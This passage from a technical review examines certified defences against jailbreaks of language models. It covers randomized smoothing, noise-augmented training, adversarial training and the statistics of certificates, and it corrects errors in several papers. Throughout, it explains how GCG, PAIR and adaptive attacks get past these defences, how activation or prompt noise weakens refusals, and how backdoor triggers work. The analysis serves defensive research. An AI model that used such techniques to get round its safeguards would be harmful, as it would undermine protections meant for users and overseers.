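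| Attack | Undefended | SmoothLLM, 15% / 30% | RanMASK, 15% / 30% | SelfDenoise, 15% / 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, reused prompts | 0% | 74% / 24% | 88% / 86% | 100% / 100% |
| PAIR, reused prompts | 0% | 72% / 54% | 60% / 78% | 72% / 86% |
| PAIR, aimed at the defended system | 28% | 56% / 50% | 56% / 66% | 58% / 68% |

When the noise made a request unreadable, Vicuna often replied that it didn't understand, and Ji and colleagues didn't count that as a refusal. SmoothLLM's low figure at 30% therefore doesn't mean that 76% of the attacks succeeded. Filling the gaps kept more requests recognisable, but it beat plain masking by only two percentage points at both noise levels when PAIR was aimed at the defended system.

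RanMASK's column is directly relevant to the comparison missing from the NAAT paper. Hiding 15% of the words, without any training or repair, raised the refusal rate for reused GCG prompts from 0% to 88%. Because masking alone can greatly reduce successful GCG attacks, a large reduction is weak evidence that training helped.

These refusal rates also come without a certificate, because hiding 30% of the words is too little to certify a majority vote against even one edit. Certifying against two or three edits requires hiding most of the words. At roughly that level, SelfDenoise stops filling the gaps and a model trained on sparse prompts would be most useful.

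*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* applies the same reasoning to noise that also changes characters. Its defence, DR-Smoothing, randomly damages each copy and then has a language model repair it with one of the seven rewriting operations from SemanticSmooth. The repair could restore the attack along with the request. The paper argues that the two steps don't cancel out, because the noise damages individual words while the rewriting works from the meaning of the whole prompt. This is convincing for a GCG suffix, which has no meaning to restore, but the fictional story in a PAIR prompt is part of its meaning, and a good repair may well restore it.

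Repair works even when the developer can reach the model only through a commercial API, but it needs an extra round of text generation for each copy. Training requires access to the weights, but the trained model can then judge each copy directly.

### Perturbed training that certifies nothing by itself

Several other methods also disturb a model's inputs or internal values during training and are easy to confuse with NAAT. Unlike NAAT, they produce a model that answers each prompt once, without noise or a vote, so there are no random copies of the prompt whose overlap a proof could use.

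*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning. It draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of each token's embedding and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of coordinates per token and α sets the strength. The total displacement is about α/√3 whatever the length of the text, so each token in a longer text moves less.

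Jain and colleagues added noise during training to improve a model's answers. When they tuned Llama-2-7B on a standard set of instructions, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older model 29.8% of the time without the noise and 64.7% with it. They think the noise stops the model from copying the exact wording and format of its training examples. The method also improved the answers of the chat version of Llama-2, but they warned that it may have affected that model's ability to avoid toxic output. Noise in training does not make a model safer unless the training data teaches safety.

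Adversarial training replaces random noise with input changes chosen to make the model misbehave. In each round, one procedure searches for such a change, and another trains the model to behave well despite it. Running GCG for every training example would be far too slow, so *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) searches among small shifts of the embeddings instead. Gradient methods can find these shifts quickly, even though no user could type them. Unlike a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, the attacks adapt to the model as it changes.

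*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) trains a model against changes to its residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer reads and updates. The method uses prompts paired with a harmless and a harmful answer. It looks for a change of limited size that steers the model towards bad behaviour, and trains the model to give the harmless answer despite this change.

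More recent work has tried to strengthen adversarial training and explain why it carries over to real prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some real token attacks to the embedding shifts at a similar running time. It also cites a 2025 study by Fu and others, who found that training against suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length.

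*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves that training against larger embedding shifts gives a better bound against suffix attacks. However, the proof concerns linear transformers, which are much simpler networks, trained to fit linear relationships. It may help explain what happens in a chat model, but it doesn't certify that a chat model is robust.

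A developer can still use adversarial training as a step towards a certificate. The proof allows any base model, and Salman and colleagues note that earlier work on images used adversarial training to prepare base classifiers for smoothing. The developer would then need to add the noise and the vote, and measure p on noisy copies. A model that withstands deliberately chosen shifts in its embeddings may not recognise a request with three quarters of its words missing.

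*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses noise both in fine-tuning and when the model is running, but to defend against backdoors rather than jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, to be set off by a particular trigger in the input. Noise in the fine-tuning data is meant to weaken the backdoor, and noise in the input to disrupt the trigger.

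### Refusals under noise the model hasn't seen

Noise can also make an ordinary model less safe. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) gave open models harmful requests and added Gaussian noise to the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers. They left the requests unchanged. The table gives the average share of answers that a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged harmful, both without noise and at the most damaging noise level tested for each model.

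| Model | Without noise | Most damaging noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 30% | 35% |

The share of harmful answers could rise abruptly as noise increased. For Llama-3, raising the noise level σ from 0.005 to 0.0075 increased the share from 4.5% to 32%. No attacker had chosen the noise, and the models could still write coherent text.

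Shahani and Scheutz looked for noise levels that had a clear effect without making the answers incoherent, so these figures describe the range where the damage was greatest. Llama Guard 2 may also have counted some confused answers as harmful, although the researchers checked answers by hand. As the noise increased, Qwen2.5 went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no text at all. Shahani and Scheutz suspect that reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness made its refusals more robust, but they didn't test this by training otherwise identical models with and without it.

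Their claim that deeper safety tuning gives no extra protection has weaker support. It comes from an experiment in which they tuned Gemma 2B on arithmetic problems for different lengths of time and then added noise. All versions scored similarly under heavy noise. Safety tuning may behave the same way, but the experiment didn't test it.

Noise in the prompt has a similar effect. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models, giving the attacker 25 randomly altered versions of each harmful request. For the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, the attacker's success rate rose by up to roughly 11 to 21 percentage points. Changing scattered characters worked better than inserting a random string.

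An attacker with 25 tries can exploit occasional failures that a majority vote would overrule. Suppose a model refuses each random version with 95% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it answers at least one of 25 versions is about 72%, but the chance that it answers more than half is practically zero. Noise can therefore protect a system that returns only the result of the vote, even though it helps an attacker who sees every answer. This protection depends on p being high. If noise alone turns most refusals into harmful answers, as it could for a model with weak safety training, voting makes harmful answers even more likely.

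Adversarial training helped only partly in these tests. Vega and colleagues found that its protection carried over to random changes, but that weaker changes could get around it. A model may handle strong disturbances that resemble those it was trained on and still fail on milder ones that don't. Training at one noise level therefore does not show that a model is safe at another, even one that looks easier.

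In a smoothed model, the defender chooses the noise and can train the model on examples with noise from the same distribution. The attacker can change the words in a prompt but not how the system chooses which words to mask. Masked copies of an attacked prompt may still look unlike anything in the training data, because the attacker's visible edits can be arbitrarily strange, but the bound already assumes that the model fails on every copy where an edit is visible.

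There is no reason to expect that training on hidden tokens will make the model resistant to activation noise or random spelling changes. Shahani and Scheutz suggest adding activation noise during safety training but leave it to future work. The tuned model may also become less reliable on complete prompts, which it has to read if it answers the user after the vote. With LoRA, the developer could use the added matrices for the vote and switch them off for the answer, so that the original model answers any prompt that passes.

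## Computing a certificate and checking a published one

The bound for hidden tokens requires a value for p, the refusal probability. There are usually too many possible copies to test, so a developer runs the model on a sample and uses the votes to calculate how low p could plausibly be. Anyone can use the same calculation to check a published radius, and the radii that Cheng and colleagues report fail this check.

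### From a count of refusals to a radius

The standard procedure comes from Cohen and colleagues. Adapted to a known harmful request and hidden tokens, it has five steps:

1. The developer chooses the number of tokens shown, the number of copies N and the accepted chance of error α. A common value for α is 0.001, which gives 99.9% confidence.
2. The model judges N independently drawn copies of the request, and the developer counts the refusals, K.
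3. The developer calculates a lower limit for p from K and N.
4. If this limit is not above the voting threshold τ, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.
5. Otherwise, the developer tries r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps the last r for which the lower limit minus (1 − ρ) is still above τ.

Step 3 normally uses the Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934. The lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of K or more refusals in N copies is α. If p were lower, that many refusals would be even less likely. Statistical software can compute the limit as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1. When the model refuses all N copies, the limit is α^(1/N).

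| Copies, all refused | Lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 |

Ten unanimous refusals therefore only just establish that the model refuses more than half of all copies.

For the earlier 40-token request, with ten tokens shown and a majority vote, certifying two edits requires p to be above 94.2%. If the model refuses 960 of 1,000 copies, the observed share is 96%, but the lower limit on p is only about 93.7%, so the certificate covers one edit. If the model refuses 9,600 of 10,000 copies, the observed share is the same, but the lower limit rises to about 95.4%, so the certificate covers two edits.

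Cohen and colleagues' own procedure adds a step to guess the winning label, because an image classifier can choose among many. It uses 100 noisy copies for the guess and then 100,000 fresh copies to bound that label's probability. Using the same copies for both would favour a label that happened to do well in that sample. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (fingerprints used to recognise altered copies of an image), also draws two independent samples for this reason. A developer certifying a refusal can skip the guess, since they fixed the label before drawing any copies.

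The defence also has to sample at run time, so a close vote may go either way by chance. Cohen and colleagues handle this with a statistical test that returns the majority decision only when its lead is unlikely to be luck, and abstains otherwise. They warn that an attacker who can't overturn the true majority may still push the vote so close to one half that the system abstains most of the time. A chatbot's developer has to decide whether an abstention lets the prompt through or refuses it. Letting it through would give the attacker what they want, while refusing it would also turn away some harmless users.

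The developer can also avoid close votes by certifying a larger majority. To guarantee that at least 55% of copies lead to a refusal after two edits, the 40-token request would need a p of 0.992 instead of 0.942.

### How many copies to draw

Published sample sizes differ. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 10,000 to bound its probability, at 95% confidence. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 and 5,000 at the same confidence. *AdaptDel* (2025), which certifies text classifiers by deleting random tokens, uses 1,000 copies to predict and 4,000 to certify.

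The number of copies needed depends mainly on the voting threshold. For the 40-token request under a majority vote, 117 unanimous refusals are enough to certify two edits at 99.9% confidence. More copies could not certify a third edit, because with three edits the attacker's changes would be visible in more than half of the copies.

A very low refusal threshold makes large samples much more useful. Suppose the noise hides each token with probability 0.1 and the system refuses when more than 46 in a million copies are flagged, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues. At 99.9% confidence, certifying three edits then takes about 7,200 copies, all of them flagged, and certifying four takes about 128,000. A developer with 100,000 copies, all flagged, could certify four edits at 99% confidence but only three at 99.9%, so readers need the confidence level to interpret a published radius.

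The confidence level describes the procedure, not a particular certificate. The lower limit exceeds the true p in at most one run in 1,000. Across 100 certified requests, the chance that at least one limit is too high can therefore be as much as 10%. A developer who wants 99.9% confidence in all 100 at once can divide α by 100. With large samples, this lowers the limit only slightly. After 100,000 unanimous refusals, for example, it falls from 0.99993 to 0.99988.

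Repeating the test until it succeeds is a more serious error. If a request's true p is just too low for a certificate and the developer draws a fresh sample 100 times, the chance that at least one sample wrongly supports a certificate can approach 10%. The same problem arises when a developer tries nine noise levels and reports the best radius for each request. Trying several values of r against a single lower limit is safe, because the results can be wrong only if that limit is wrong.

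*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) explains why a fixed sample size is wasteful. The standard procedure runs all 100,000 copies of a request even if the first ten make it obvious that the request can't be certified. If 100,000 copies are slightly too few, the developer can't simply draw more, because the first test has used up the whole error allowance.

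His solution is a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with the chosen confidence. One version updates the limit after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on. The update after 2^k copies uses 1/(k(k + 1)) of the error allowance, which is a half for the first update, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. These shares never add up to more than the whole allowance, so the developer can look after every doubling and stop as soon as the answer is clear. If the model refused every copy of the 40-token request, this schedule would certify two edits after 256 copies.

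Voráček also shows that the Clopper-Pearson limit is more conservative than necessary, especially when p is close to one. A sample of N copies has only N + 1 possible counts, so the limit can take only N + 1 values. With 100 copies at 99.9% confidence, it can't rise above 0.933 even if the model makes no mistakes. He removes the excess conservatism by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the calculation. A draw of 0.5 would raise the limit after 100 refusals out of 100 from 0.933 to about 0.940. The developer has to accept the first draw, since redrawing until the number is favourable would invalidate the guarantee.

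*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes replacing most of the sampling with a proxy certificate that needs less computation, and compares it with smoothing that uses 2,000 model passes per input. The proxy's guarantee is marginal, meaning it limits wrong approvals on average over inputs rather than for each input. Errors could still be common within some group of requests, and an attacker can choose requests from that group.

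### A radius that is one too large

Even with a valid lower limit, the last step of the procedure is easy to get wrong. The printed algorithm for RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues' method, starts with zero edited words and adds one for as long as the condition holds. When the condition fails, the algorithm returns the current number, which is the first number of edits it could not certify, so the correct radius is one less than the number returned.

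This would explain why *MaskPure* lists an impossible median of one word for RanMASK with 40% of the words hidden. With 60% hidden, the listed median is two, but a majority vote can certify at most one. If the researchers' program works as printed, their headline medians should be four words instead of five for news articles, and one instead of two for film reviews.

Zeng and colleagues also reduce the attacker's estimated effect by multiplying 1 − ρ by a factor that they approximate with p. CluCERT later used the same approximation. Zeng and colleagues checked it on only 200 random sets of edited positions, so even the corrected medians are not worst-case bounds.

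### The results reported for NAAT

Cheng and colleagues combine NAAT with a majority vote over copies of the prompt that each show a fixed share of the user's tokens. They report using 100,000 copies per certificate, with 99.9% confidence. The table gives their main results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against GCG.

| Share of tokens shown | GCG success | Average certified radius | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
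| Undefended model | 84.2% | 0 | 96.5% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 14.6 tokens | 94.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 18.4 tokens | 86.5% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 22.5 tokens | 68.2% |

"Defending language models against jailbreaks with noise-augmented alignment and provable bounds" recommends showing 70% of the tokens. At that setting, TAP's success rate fell from 68.9% to 0.8% and AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%. If the certificates were correct, an attacker could replace any 14 tokens of a typical harmful request and the system would still refuse it, whereas Chen and colleagues certified refusal for about two replaced tokens.

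### The theorem and its proof disagree

The theorem of Cheng and colleagues states that r edits cannot change the majority decision if

pA − pB > 1 − 2ρ.

Here pA is the lower limit for the probability of the winning decision and pB is the upper limit for the runner-up. For a harmful request, these are refusal and compliance. The proof printed below the theorem arrives at a different condition:

pA − pB > 2(1 − ρ).

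The proof requires a margin exactly one larger than the theorem does. In the worst case, the edits lower the share of refusals by 1 − ρ and raise the share of compliant answers by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by 2(1 − ρ). The original gap must be larger than this reduction, the same condition Levine and Feizi derived for images in 2019. The proof is sound up to its last line, where Cheng and colleagues wrongly state that substituting the formula for ρ gives the theorem's inequality.

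With only two decisions, pB is 1 − pA, and the difference becomes easier to interpret. The stated condition reduces to

pA − (1 − ρ) > 0,

and the proved condition to

pA − (1 − ρ) > 0.5.

The left-hand side is the guaranteed share of refusals after the attack, so the stated condition ensures only that some copies will still lead to a refusal. A majority vote needs most of them to, which the proved condition ensures. Zeng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also require a value above one half, but they subtract a smaller term.

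An example from the same paper shows the consequence. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that behaves normally until it reads a hidden trigger token, and then always gives the attacker's preferred answer. They use it to argue that their bound can't be improved. Suppose this model refuses every copy of a harmful request, where each copy shows 70% of the tokens, and the attacker then replaces one token with the trigger.

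- A copy hides the edited position with probability ρ = 0.3.
- Before the attack, pA is 1 and pB is 0, so the margin is 1.
- The stated condition requires a margin above 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the theorem certifies the refusal.
- After the attack, the trigger is visible in 70% of the copies, and the model complies with all of those.
- Only 30% of the copies still lead to a refusal, so the majority vote lets the harmful request through.

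With 70% of the tokens shown, the proved condition requires a margin above 1.4 to certify even one edit. A margin can't exceed 1, so the proof can't certify any edits at this setting, however well NAAT has trained the model. Cheng and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92.1% for one edit and 73.5% for five, but both figures should be zero.

The mistake may have begun as an algebraic slip, since the paper uses both versions of the condition. For prompts with every token shown, it gives a required margin of 1, which follows from the theorem. A few lines later, for prompts with few tokens shown, it gives the approximate form of the proved condition. The published radii can't have come from the proved condition, which would have given zero at the recommended setting.

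The stated condition would be valid if the system refused whenever at least one of all the possible copies would be flagged, because any guaranteed share above zero would then be enough. But this rule isn't the one Cheng and colleagues describe, and it would refuse a harmless prompt because of a single false alarm among millions of copies.

### What 100,000 copies could show

The reported radii are too large even under the weaker, stated condition. The best possible result is a refusal of all 100,000 copies, which gives a lower limit for p of

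0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999931.

The stated condition requires this limit to be above 1 − ρ, so ρ must be above 0.000069. With 70% of the tokens shown, ρ is at most 0.3 for one edit, and each further edit multiplies it by 0.3 or slightly less. After seven edits it is at most

0.3⁷ ≈ 0.000219,

which is enough. After eight it is at most

0.3⁸ ≈ 0.000066,

which is just too small. No request can therefore have a radius above seven. Cheng and colleagues report a median of eight and an average of 14.6, and an average can't be larger than the largest possible value. To certify 15 edits under the stated condition, the model would have to refuse about 480 million copies of the request without one exception.

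Seven is itself generous, because it assumes a very long prompt. A 40-token prompt with 28 tokens shown could reach only six.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other noise levels that Cheng and colleagues tested. Both maximums assume that the prompt is long, that exactly the given share of its tokens is shown, and that all 100,000 responses are refusals.

| Share of tokens shown | Reported median radius | Maximum under the stated condition | Maximum under the proved condition |
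|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 42 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
| 40% | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 60% | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Every reported median is above the maximum that the proof allows. Three are also above the maximum for the stated condition, so replacing one condition with the other can't fully explain the numbers. The researchers may have used the observed share of refusals instead of the lower limit, or a different formula.

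The requests may also be too short to support a radius of 14 or 15. If an attacker edits more tokens than the defence hides, every copy shows at least one edit and ρ is zero. With 70% of the tokens shown, a radius that large needs a prompt of about 50 tokens, but most requests in collections such as AdvBench are a single sentence.

The number of copies sampled limits the radius that can be certified. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at this limit. If Cheng and colleagues computed their certificates correctly, their certified accuracy with 70% of tokens shown should drop to zero after seven edits at the latest.

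The NAAT results also lack the peak that Levine and Feizi found when they varied the number of visible pixels. On handwritten digits, the median radius was three pixels with 20 shown, eight with 40 or 45, and four with 100. The NAAT radius keeps growing as fewer tokens are shown, down to the sparsest setting. With 10% of the tokens shown, certified accuracy for five edits is 98.5%, while accuracy on exam questions is 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A model that refuses whenever it can't understand a prompt would have very high certified accuracy in these conditions. The refusal rate for harmless requests at the same noise level would show whether this happened.

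### Numbers that do not match

Several other figures in the paper conflict, and some of the conflicts look like misreadings of the results table. The text gives SmoothLLM a certified accuracy of 4.2% and an average radius of 2.10 tokens. In the table, its certified accuracy against GCG is 62.1%, its radius is 4.2, and 2.10 is the time per prompt in seconds. Both values in the text seem to come from the wrong columns. The text also gives the NAAT system a certified accuracy of 94.1%, but the table lists that as its benign accuracy and 89.4% as its certified accuracy.

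A second table breaks certified accuracy down by type of harm. The text gives SmoothLLM's average for one edit as 37.8%, but the table lists 72.1% for one edit and 37.8% for three. The text therefore makes this competing method look much worse than the table does.

The figures for harmless use are harder to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues define benign accuracy as the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions. With 70% of the tokens shown, this score is 94.1% in the main results but 67.9% in the table that compares noise levels. Showing 50% of the tokens instead lowers the score by 7.6 percentage points in one table and 2.1 in the other, so the two sets of figures don't differ by a constant factor. They probably come from different tests, only one of which can be MMLU. The claim that the defence barely affects ordinary use therefore depends on which table is correct and what the other one measured.

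The reported times are also inconsistent. With 70% of the tokens shown, a prompt takes 1.95 seconds in one table and 98 milliseconds in the other. Showing fewer tokens makes the system slower in the first table but faster in the second.

The average certified radius also changes with the attack. With 70% of the tokens shown, it is 14.6 for GCG, 15.2 for TAP and 14.3 for AutoDAN. It should not change, because a certificate for a harmful request depends only on the request, the noise and the model, and covers every attack within the radius. The researchers may have calculated the radii around the attacked prompts, which would also explain how the prompts were long enough to have 15 hidden tokens. But such a radius covers further edits to the jailbreak and does not protect the original request.

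The main benchmark, JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful requests, so a single run against all of them would give a whole percentage. Success rates such as 1.2% and 84.2% must therefore be averages over repeated runs or come from a larger set of prompts. Which one it is matters for a rate as low as 1.2%, because that is only about one request in 100.

A certificate based on 100,000 random copies holds with 99.9% confidence, as the paper states in its description of the experiments, although the abstract calls the certificate deterministic.

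### What can still be used

The error affects neither the formula for ρ, which comes from counting, nor the rest of the proof. A developer who replaces the theorem's condition with the proved one has a valid certificate, but the proved condition requires much heavier noise than Cheng and colleagues recommend. With 30% of the tokens shown, the system can certify one edit if the model refuses more than 80% of the copies. With 10% shown, it can certify five edits in a long prompt if the model refuses more than 91%.

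The published results give a rough idea of whether NAAT could reach the second figure. If the reported median of 28 edits with 10% of the tokens shown came from the stated condition, the lower limit for p was about 0.95 for the median prompt. Under the proved condition, the same votes would certify five edits. This estimate is speculative because some of the other medians fit neither condition, but five edits would still be a large radius for a language model.

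The low exam score does not necessarily rule out this noise level. A system could use the sparse copies only to decide whether to refuse, then answer accepted prompts from the complete text. Its performance on harmless prompts would then depend on how many of them it wrongly refused, which the published results do not include.

Cheng and colleagues state that their supplementary material includes the code, trained models and data. The most useful correction would be to add, for each request, its length in tokens and how many of its 100,000 copies the model refused. Anyone could then calculate the lower limit and the correct radius without running the model again.

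The measured attack rates do not depend on the theorem. Cheng and colleagues obtained them by running GCG, TAP and AutoDAN, then classifying the answers with Llama Guard 3 and a search for typical refusal phrases. If other researchers can reproduce the fall from 84.2% to 1.2%, the defence stops most of the attacks in that test. But with 70% of the tokens shown, that would be an experimental finding without a worst-case guarantee.

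## Bounds that rest on how attacks have behaved

Some published bounds cover attacks that worst-case proofs cannot, such as a suffix longer than the request. They give the probability that a defence blocks an attack, assuming the attack stops working once random noise has changed enough of it. Researchers support this assumption with measurements on existing jailbreaks, but a new attack may not satisfy it, in which case the certificate gives no guarantee, as Pratap and colleagues acknowledge.

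### Counting the changed characters

Robey and colleagues derived the first bound of this kind for SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. They call a suffix that jailbreaks the model k-unstable if it fails whenever k or more of its characters change and still works whenever fewer do.

Read literally, this definition is almost impossible to satisfy. It requires the attack to fail for every string of the same length that differs from the suffix in at least k places. If a second run of GCG found a different working suffix for the same request, neither suffix would be k-unstable. The calculation needs only the weaker condition that random changes of this size stop the attack.

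The calculation has two stages. Suppose the prompt has m characters, w of them belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces M characters at random positions. The probability that exactly i of those positions lie in the suffix is

C(w, i) × C(m − w, M − i) / C(m, M).

A replacement can also match the original character by chance, which happens 1% of the time with Robey and colleagues' 100-character alphabet. For each i, the formula therefore includes the probability that at least k of the i replacements differ from the original characters. Summing over every i from k upwards gives h, the probability that one altered copy doesn't produce a jailbreak.

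The second stage is the vote. The attack succeeds only if more than half of the N copies produce a jailbreak, so the probability that the defence succeeds is

D = Σ C(N, t) hᵗ (1 − h)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N.

The table gives D for ten copies and the average GCG prompt against Llama-2, which had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix.

| Changes needed to stop the attack (k) | D with 5% of characters replaced | D with 10% replaced |
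|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | Practically 0% | 99.3% |

With 5% noise, SmoothLLM replaces only eight characters. If k is eight, all of them would have to land in the suffix, which happens in about 1% of copies. Adding copies in this case only makes the vote more likely to give the wrong result. Extra copies help only if the developer chooses enough noise to bring h above one half.

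The first formula above corrects a misprint in Robey and colleagues' paper, which has C(M, i) instead of C(w, i). Pratap and colleagues repeat the misprint. With C(M, i) and the numbers for 10% noise, the probabilities of all possible outcomes would add up to about 0.000016 instead of 1.

### How quickly attacks stop working

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether real attacks are k-unstable. They prepared GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 harmful requests, changed different numbers of characters in the adversarial text, and measured how often the attacks still worked on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. If attacks were k-unstable, each one would work with fewer than k characters changed and fail with k or more.

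The measured success rate falls quickly over the first few changes and then levels off above zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted a curve to each combination of model, attack and noise. For GCG on Llama-2, the success rate after k changes is approximately

- 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 when the changes are scattered swaps, and
- 0.165 × e^(−0.112k) + 0.043 when they form one continuous patch.

They explain the shape by supposing that an attack depends on a few critical characters. If every change has the same independent chance of hitting one of them, the share of attacks left intact shrinks by a constant factor with each change. Under this assumption, the fitted curves imply that the chance is about 31% for each swapped character and 11% for each character in a patch. The constants at the end of the formulas, 1.3% and 4.3%, are the shares of attacks that keep working however many characters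 change.

PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value. The attack's prompts work through their meaning, which usually remains clear after a few misspellings.

To allow for surviving attacks, Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if an altered copy with at least k changed suffix characters still produces a jailbreak with probability at most ε. The bound for one copy becomes

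h ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the replaced characters lie in the suffix),

and the vote works as before. Setting ε to zero removes the allowance for survivors.

In their example, an organisation wants SmoothLLM to block at least 95% of GCG-style attacks on Llama-2, and accepts a 5% attack success rate once enough characters have changed. On the curve for swaps, the success rate falls to 5% after 5.49 changes, so k is rounded up to 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 of them.

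On average, ten of the 24 replacements land in the suffix, and the probability that at least six do is 97.8%. This gives h ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. The bound ignores the chance that a replacement matches the original character, but accounting for it would lower the bound only to 0.927. With ten copies, the vote blocks the attack with a probability of at least 99.998%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that ten copies are typically enough for the 95% target, but by this formula two copies give 99.5%, because the attack would have to succeed on both.

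The result depends heavily on k. If attackers found suffixes that withstood a few more changes, the same ten copies and the same ε would give much weaker bounds:

| k | Lower bound on h | Lower bound on D |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.929 | 99.998% |
| 8 | 0.820 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.553 | 75% |
| 12 | 0.242 | 7% |

Patches could not meet the organisation's requirement. On the fitted curve, the success rate falls to 5% only after 28 changes, but a patch covering 10% of this prompt has 24 characters. The formula for patches also contains a counting error. It assumes a patch can overlap the suffix from either side, but nothing follows the suffix, so the probabilities in this example add up to 1.11.

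### What the fitted ε leaves out

The 99.998% figure applies to a single suffix whose altered copies survive at most 5% of the time. The fitted curve gives the average over a collection of attacks, not the survival rate of any one suffix, and suffixes with very different rates can produce the same average.

Suppose 95% of the suffixes always fail after six changes and the other 5% always survive. The average survival rate is 5%, as in the example. But voting can't stop the suffixes that survive, because every copy with enough changes still produces a jailbreak. About 5% of the attacks would get through however many copies the system used, while the formula's upper bound is one in 48,000.

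Robey and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real problem. Swapping 10% of the characters replaces about nine characters in an average Llama-2 suffix, and according to Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curve, the attack then survives in a single copy about 2.5% of the time. If it survived independently in each copy at this rate, two copies would both produce a jailbreak in about 0.06% of cases. Robey and colleagues measured 3.1%, about 50 times that rate.

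The comparison is rough because the two papers used different sets of attacks, and Robey and colleagues' judge sometimes counted confused answers as jailbreaks. Still, one would expect a large gap if a few prompts survived almost any noise. A developer could check for such prompts by running many altered copies of each attack and estimating ε separately for each attack.

The averages may also include attacks that never worked. With no characters changed, the curve for swaps gives a success rate of 30.5% and the curve for patches gives 20.8%. Both should equal the success rate of the unaltered prompts, so at least one curve is unreliable for small changes. At either rate, most of the attacks would have failed before any noise was added. If 30.5% worked at first and 4.4% still worked after six swaps, then about 14% of the working attacks survived. Using 0.14 for ε would lower the bound for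 ten copies to about 99.8%, which is still above the target, but this holds only if all the suffixes were equally fragile.

Sampling error also adds uncertainty. If 25 of 500 attacks survived, the observed rate would be 5%, but at the 99.9% confidence level that certificates commonly use, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. A cautious developer would put this upper limit into the formula instead of a point on a fitted curve.

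None of these corrections deals with an attacker who responds to the defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra state that their attacker cannot see the random choices or adjust the suffix to the altered copies within one run of SmoothLLM. Their ε comes from existing GCG and PAIR prompts. An attacker who knows how SmoothLLM works can test candidate suffixes under similar noise and keep those that still work, which changes the population of attacks that ε was meant to describe. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend refitting the curve for each deployment and acknowledge that it may not hold beyond the models and attacks they tested.

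### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, by Lin, Niu and colleagues, presents a bound for any defence that votes over altered copies. Their own defence, DR-Smoothing, has four steps:

1. The system makes N copies of the prompt and damages q% of each. It randomly chooses between character noise (insertions, swaps or patches) and word noise (insertions, substitutions or deletions).
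2. A language model repairs each copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewriting operations, which the system picks at random or with a small trained network.
3. The protected model answers each repaired copy, and a judge marks each answer as an acceptance or a refusal.
4. If more than half of the answers are acceptances, the model answers the original prompt. Otherwise, the system returns one of the refusals.

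The last step keeps harmless users from getting an answer to a garbled question. However, if an attack wins the vote, the model then receives it intact. In the paper's formula, the model answers G, the harmful request without the attack, but a deployed system receives only the complete prompt and can't separate the request from the attack.

The theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. Let h now be the probability that the model refuses one altered copy, and let δ be the accepted risk that the vote fails. (The paper calls this risk ε, but it is unrelated to the ε of Kumarappan and Mehrotra.) The vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

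h ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

With ten copies and a 5% risk, h must be at least 0.89. With 100 copies, 0.62 is enough, because the result of a larger vote varies less.

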